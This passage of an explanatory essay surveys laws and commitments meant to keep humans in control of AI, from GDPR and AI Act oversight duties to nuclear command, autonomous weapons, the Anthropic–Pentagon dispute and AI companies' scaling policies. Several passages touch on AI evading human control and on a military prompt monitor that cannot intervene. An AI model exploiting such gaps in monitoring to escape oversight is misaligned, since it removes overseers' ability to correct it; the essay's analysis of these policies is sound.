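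Tom Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to disagree and enough time to act on the disagreement. An inspector could check for both by reading job descriptions and counting the cases each reviewer handles in a day. Independent judgment is much harder to establish, because a caseworker who sees the system's recommendation first may sincerely believe that they would have reached the same answer alone. An office could test this by having some caseworkers decide before they see the recommendation, though that would use up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

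The committee's other proposals go further than any British law. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and some uses would be illegal. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bans would cover the development of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread harm, including by evading human control. It also reports that in July 2024 ministers promised legislation on the most powerful models, but had not introduced a dedicated bill more than two years later.

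The government had two months to respond. It made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Privacy International has joined other groups in writing to the prime minister. Burnham appealed to Parliament for human control over AI about two weeks after the deadline.

### The European proposal to rewrite Article 22

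In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made the same complaint.

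The change could undo part of the SCHUFA judgment, even though the article already allowed the same exceptions, because the new wording starts from permission and the judgment started from a prohibition. Europe's data protection authorities wanted the text to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. They also asked for clarification so that the changes would be "meaningful and legally sound" (EDPB and EDPS (2026)).

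National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, then retreated from the Commission's version. EDRi welcomed a first compromise draft that dropped the change to Article 22 (*The Digital Omnibus*). By May 2026 a revised draft stated that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions (Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*).

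Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, keeps part of the Commission's idea in its explanatory text. Under its passage on when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, a company could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. A bank with a hundred loan officers could then call full automation necessary, even if those officers had made the same decisions the year before. On this reading, the contract exception could cover a large share of private lending and insurance while the right itself stayed in the text. This resembles the redefinitions in the case histories, although the bank's customers could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

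EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks with the European Parliament can start once Parliament settles its own position. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS (*Data Privacy Ranking*). Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

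### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for how companies build AI systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to the person affected by a decision. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Providers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

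- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act lets countries waive this two-person rule for police and border work where they consider it disproportionate.

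Only that rule about matches comes close to reserving a decision for humans. Elsewhere, Article 14 requires that people be *able* to intervene. A system could reject thousands of job applicants without anyone reviewing them individually, as long as a trained overseer could step in. Only Article 22 would restrict this. The trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggested that being aware of automation bias is a weak protection.

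These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period, but four months later the Commission proposed a delay.

Legislators separated the delay from the GDPR changes so that it could pass before the August deadline (Addleshaw Goddard (2026)). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), six days before the duties would have started. The regulation postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Mondaq). For AI built into regulated products, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

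The official reason is that the technical standards, the guidance and some of the national authorities were not ready (Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). This is a real problem, because a company that tried to comply without the standards might have spent a lot of money and still failed. The standards set out how to prove, for instance, that an overseer can interpret a system's output, and the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines.

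Digital rights groups see a broader campaign of deregulation that goes too far, while industry complains that deregulation is too slow (Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Both explanations of the delay can be true. The Commission was responsible for some of the missing guidance, so the EU was partly excusing itself from a deadline because it had not done the work. Companies also help write the standards, and those that dislike the law have less reason to hurry if late standards delay it.

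The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards were ready, or by a final date if they were not. The adopted text set fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This removes the incentive to delay the standards, because the duties will begin whether or not the standards exist. But the duties will not begin before those dates even if the standards are ready early, and legislators can still move the dates again in autumn 2027.

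The delay also has an effect like that of the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, though those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case (Modulos). The delay therefore gives companies sixteen more months to sell stand-alone systems that may never have to meet Article 14. By the time the duties apply, many employers may depend on these systems and resist ending the exemption.

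The same regulation also made the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). Legislators added these bans on recognisable acts with obvious victims while postponing the oversight duties, whose benefits are harder to see.

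### American states and the federal government

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Health insurers may still use AI to approve care, so patients can still benefit from quick approvals. The law restricts only the decisions that save insurers money and may harm patients. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

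The state's medical association sponsored the bill, so Seip would probably have called it a case of doctors binding insurers. The law therefore has a capable defender, but that does not make the review thorough. Doctors working for insurers have been accused of signing software's refusals in bulk, and a signature does not show whether the doctor reviewed the case. State law also cannot reach employers that insure their own workers, because federal law governs those plans.

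The federal government uses a similar rule in a Medicare trial that began in six states in January 2026. Contractors use software to help screen requests for certain treatments for older people, but only a clinician may refuse a request. Medicare pays the contractors a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to prefer clinicians who agree when the software recommends refusal.

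Colorado's 2024 AI Act was much wider, covering important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and people could have appealed an AI system's rejection to a human where technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they failed to agree on changes and postponed the Act to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that relies more on notices and explanations and is due to take effect in January 2027.

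Legislators backed away from both Colorado's Act and the EU's Article 14 before either had applied. The kind of delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended mostly helped the laws' opponents here. Companies could already estimate what compliance would cost them, but nobody had yet won an appeal to a human or kept a job because an overseer stepped in, so the laws had few beneficiaries to defend them. A legislature might do better to put a small part of its rule, such as the right to appeal, into effect immediately.

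Congress can also override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block the enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. The order criticised Colorado's Act by name. It could not repeal any state's law, but the risk of a lawsuit or lost funding gives states another reason to weaken their laws.

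Supporters of a single national law are right that fifty different definitions of a human decision would be expensive to follow. But if Congress overrode state laws without reserving any decisions for humans in federal law, it would undo the commitments of states that wanted them and lose the chance to compare how different rules work.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has taken the opposite approach and lets companies test AI under relaxed rules, with state monitoring. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI there to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. In a pilot that began on 5 October, AI from another company, Nolla Health, may issue *new* prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

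Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that human review shrinks as the pilot proceeds. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, doctors review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

This rule includes a schedule for loosening its own restrictions, so the system can gain authority without a repeal, and Adelstein's worry that a restriction will outlive its purpose hardly applies. The short list of treatments stays in place as the review loosens, so it also acts as the kind of ceiling that Amador and colleagues recommend.

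The patient counts allow a rough estimate of what the state will know at each step. A system that made serious mistakes in 3 percent of cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of making none in the first 100 patients. A system that made them in 0.6 percent of cases would have about the same chance of making none in 500. These estimates assume that doctors catch every serious mistake, that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the company does not replace the model. An AI company may want to replace its model every few months, and each replacement would weaken the evidence unless the count began again.

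An undetected error rate of up to 3 percent may be acceptable for skin creams, since most patients who get the wrong one will notice and stop using it, but it would not be acceptable for chemotherapy. A state that copied the schedule for more dangerous drugs would therefore need much larger patient counts. It would also need to state how many mistakes send the system back to full review, because a schedule based on patient counts alone would keep relaxing review even while doctors were correcting the system every day.

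## Limits on AI in nuclear command and autonomous weapons

Utah's regulators can count an AI system's mistakes on real patients before they relax their review, but nobody can collect a similar record for nuclear war. Governments with armed rivals also have reasons not to wait for that kind of evidence. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which may leave a president less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire back. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone has an advantage.

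Breaches are also unusually hard to detect. From the ground, a drone that picks its own target looks the same as one that a pilot steers, and a software update can remove the pilot overnight. Governments keep their nuclear command systems secret, so a country willing to limit its use of AI only if its rival does the same has few ways to check.

### Promises about the decision to launch

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had not said this jointly before. The statement is one sentence in the governments' accounts of the meeting, so either could abandon it without breaking a treaty. The statement doesn't define control, and neither country can inspect the other's command system.

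The Biden–Xi sentence is also narrower than the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision about nuclear use. It would allow AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and rank the possible replies, as long as a president picked one. With ten minutes to choose, the president might do little more than accept the top-ranked one.

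The pledge is firmest on the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which presidents have little wish to give up anyway. The stronger temptation is to let AI speed up warning and planning. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

The US defence act for fiscal 2025, signed in December 2024, states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including crews' checks that an order is genuine and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

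| Commitment | What it covers | Cost of a breach | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Informing, making and executing the decision | Embarrassment | Each government checks itself |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Embarrassment | Each government checks itself |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Safeguards, and human action in carrying out the president's decision | Questions from Congress, perhaps a smaller budget | Congress, partly in secret |

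Governments have since shown little interest in further commitments. In late 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

The best-known argument for human control is the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In September 1983, his computers showed five American missiles approaching. He judged that a real attack would not begin with so few and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

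No amount of testing can establish how far a government should trust a warning system's alarms, because that also depends on how often real surprise attacks happen, which nobody knows. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm once in ten years, and real surprise attacks come once in a thousand years. Only about one alarm in a hundred is then real. Even if AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, an alarm would still be as likely to be false as real. An AI system could also take this into account, perhaps more calmly than a frightened official, so the example is a better argument against launching on a warning alone than for leaving the judgement to people.

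Automation might give leaders more time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership ceased, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners had reportedly considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep the officers. Leaders who trusted Perimeter had less reason to fire at the first warning, because retaliation would follow even if they died. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own AI-based "dead hand" because faster weapons leave a president too little time.

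### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A government can also build the restriction into the weapon. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. The United States developed the locks because it kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found that a lone American sentry with a rifle might be all that stopped an allied pilot from taking off with a nuclear weapon. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

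Many officers opposed the locks because a lock might jam, or an attack might destroy the communications that carried the code. Some also took the locks as a sign that their superiors did not trust them. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying conflict the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use, and never otherwise. A lock makes use without that order less likely, but it also makes the weapon less certain to work when the order comes.

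Military resistance to coded locks continued after Kennedy's order. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the locks gave only nominal protection, and presidents did not know. The US Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles for decades. In Britain, the Royal Navy objected to such locks in the 1960s, saying it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might disobey orders.

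The locks spread anyway. Engineers made them more reliable, and fear of theft and terrorism gave the military its own reasons to want them. A Pentagon official described them publicly in 1962, partly hoping the Soviet Union would copy them. The locks probably lasted mainly because preventing unauthorised launches makes a country safer whatever its rival does. A limit on AI that slows a country's weapons lacks that advantage.

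The existing locks wouldn't keep AI out either, because they check whether the code is correct, not whether a person or a computer entered it. They would reserve the decision for people only if no automated system ever received the code, and even then an official might enter it whenever a system recommended doing so.

### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main American rule on conventional weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. A commander might satisfy the directive by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then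 finds its own targets.

The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training and a legal review. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Several kinds are exempt from this review, including defences that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive it for an "urgent military need", which people who want a weapon quickly will usually be able to claim.

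Supervision can fail even where the directive relies on it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and a US Navy aircraft, killing three crew members. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the military had trained its operators to trust the software. The operators had seconds to disagree with it, compared with minutes for the doctors in the automation-bias experiments.

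The 2023 version of the directive was still in force at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in an agreement with the Pentagon. The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has asked only to be told about changes and to receive regular reports on the autonomous weapons the department approves.

### The talks in Geneva

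Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mostly under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States supported that resolution but opposed the next one a year later.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the best chance so far to start negotiating a treaty. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Brazil, proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a report in *The Guardian*. Britain did not join them. Russia, the United States and Israel resisted any timetable for binding rules. The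 United States prefers to let each state apply its own controls under existing humanitarian law, and the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons.

The convention decides by consensus, so a single government can block the rest. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and have not committed to making it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it two more years of delay. Løvold points out that a later meeting would still have to decide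 whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol, which gives opponents another chance to stop it.

China has said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it defined the weapons it would ban as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off and that learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so a treaty with that definition could pass without restraining anyone.

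The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines, and accept that the largest military powers would not join. It might still shape what suppliers sell and what soldiers consider acceptable. But each member would have to trust that rivals outside the treaty would not gain a decisive advantage and that rivals inside it were not cheating in software. A treaty with no way to detect cheating, like the Biological Weapons Convention, restrains honest governments most. Some opponents also argue that autonomous weapons could hit the right target more often than exhausted soldiers do. That may become true, but governments would have to test the weapons carefully and publish the results to show it, and few publish such results.

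### A supplier refuses

While governments argued over a treaty, Anthropic tried to impose limits by contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

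Anthropic could not enforce the limits itself. Once it has delivered a model, it cannot alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot see the military's prompts. The military version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores, so the company could learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

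The two sides discussed an escape clause. According to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Rita Lin, the judge in the case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage terms. But the escape clause was weak, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. Exceptions agreed in writing beforehand would have been easier to defend.

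At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

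Hegseth made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Lin struck down one of the designations, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

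On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, much the same objection that officers had made to coded locks sixty years earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas had worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". The judges treated unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, which had itself cited unreliability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

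The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. Courts are usually most reluctant to overrule the military in wartime, when the pressure to break limits on weapons is also greatest.

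On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by late November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

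Even a complete victory would protect Anthropic more than it would limit the Pentagon. Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier, and OpenAI had announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. The extract OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of every attack, so that clause may exclude little. OpenAI replied that the agreement fixes the rules as they stood at signing, and that running its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and staff, keeps them out of autonomous weapons. Amodei called those protections "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

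In this dispute, officials penalized the company that asked them to wait, whereas in the earlier worked example the penalty fell on officials who delegated too soon. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but it did not drop the two limits. A supplier can evidently keep a promise about its own product at great expense, but it cannot bind its competitors to that promise. A government that can switch suppliers within six months therefore loses little by dropping one.

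The Pentagon also had a reasonable objection in principle. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and another company might attach conditions that most citizens would hate. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Congress could meet this objection by writing the two limits into law for every supplier. A company that wanted the limits would then not have to defend them alone and lose the contract to a rival.

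Such a law would have to say when the limit on weapons ends. Amodei has never proposed a permanent one. In his public refusal he wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence once they are reliable enough, and he had told CBS that democracies may need them if adversaries field them first. Independent testers could check reliability, at least in part. Checking whether an adversary has fielded such weapons depends on intelligence about its software. The adversary will hide that software, and a government eager to deploy its own weapons will be inclined to believe reports that the adversary already has them. If two countries each promised only not to go first, both could end up with autonomous weapons after mistaking each other's remotely piloted drones for autonomous ones.

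## Safety promises made by AI companies

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic voluntarily abandoned its 2023 promise to stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The same day, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its two limits on military use. Anthropic lost a customer by keeping those limits, but it could have lost its place among the leading AI companies by keeping the promise to pause.

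A safety promise by an AI company binds only that company, not its competitors or society as a whole. The company's directors can usually rewrite the promise, and voters have no say in making or changing it. These promises are still worth studying because the companies that made them compete with rivals only a few months ahead or behind. They also cover letting AI systems do the research that produces their successors, a form of delegation that most of the laws discussed so far do not address.

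### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its models did little more than chat. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined the early sets of safeguards, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, because it was hard to specify what much more capable models would need.

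Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research group GovAI, that this promise always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still took the promise as firm, and Anthropic did not correct them.

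To meet the ASL-3 standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and has kept them since. Anthropic might have built some of them anyway, to avoid a scandal, but publicly setting itself a deadline probably helped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and nine more companies had one by early 2026. Legislators in California, New York and the EU later drew on these policies.

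Anthropic also changed its rules over time. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of changes that in 2024 it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, arguing that the dangers in question did not depend much on employees stealing a model. Both changes may have been sensible, but they resemble the small redefinitions that came before the repeal of the American deficit targets.

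### Three reasons for dropping it

Anthropic gave three reasons for removing the promise to pause in version 3.0.

Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once a model crossed a threshold, but the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Finally, no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to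 need help from national security agencies.

An argument about rivals underlies all three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. When tests cannot establish whether a model is dangerous, that is normally a reason to wait, and Anthropic had previously applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt. Ambiguous results explain why outsiders were not convinced by the thresholds, but they do little to justify going ahead. The political climate is the kind of pressure the promise was supposed to withstand. The point about security is stronger, because a company that has promised security measures it cannot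 achieve must either stop indefinitely or break its promise.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold under the old policy, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause. This incentive would have been strongest when the declaration mattered most, and anyone drafting a threshold should worry about it. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic had determined that its newest model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this possibility was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

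Critics regard the change as a broken commitment, and Anthropic's own wording supports them. In its summary of the 2024 version, the company referred to "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Someone who joined Anthropic because of that sentence has a fair complaint, even though a footnote contained an escape clause.

Williams and Freund also disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause at first, mainly because it makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that a published report of high risk would cause as much alarm. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they came to believe that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company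 would not honour. They argue that Anthropic's own logic implies it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

Anthropic repealed its rule openly, and the revision was partly justified. Like Colorado's legislators, the company acted before its rule had ever stopped anything, so nobody will know whether it would have paused.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The policy moves security against state hackers to the industry recommendations, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

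Much of the rest of what AI companies promise is disclosure. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company publicly grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It has met some of them early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it completed an automated method for finding holes in its biological safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. The data-entry workers Kaur studied also did well with modest targets, though they lost pay when they missed one.

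Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports also cover some models it uses only internally. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway, its board and its trustees must approve the report.

An appendix contains what remains of the promise to delay:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
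- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, but none of the announced changes restored the promise to pause. An April version clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Another version let its trustees request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, from July, was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

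### Clauses about rivals

Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some measures in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the industry, and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

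| Policy | Starting point | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | A reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended safeguards | Other developers failing to adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
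| Anthropic, 2026 | Continue, and report the risks | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all close rivals are safe |

The default matters because companies keep their strongest models secret, and evidence about them is usually poor. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards only if it has evidence that a rival has been careless, so when in doubt it should keep them. Anthropic may continue when in doubt, because it must delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are safe or that it is ahead. Dario Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead is hard to imagine.

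OpenAI's version has its own weakness, because one careless release could free every company with a similar clause to weaken its safeguards. Each company that did so would give the others another reason to do the same. As in the earlier example of two countries, mutual restraint and mutual haste could both be stable. Anthropic similarly argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It said a useful pause would need several leading laboratories, agreed conditions for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it.

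### When the threshold arrived

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company can cross it by building a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. In the policy's example, if computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times more effective, the equivalent of 9 times 9 over two normal years.

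On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended share filing, which bases the finding on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic added that it had previously noticed a major acceleration only after it happened. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which may explain why the news appeared in the filing.

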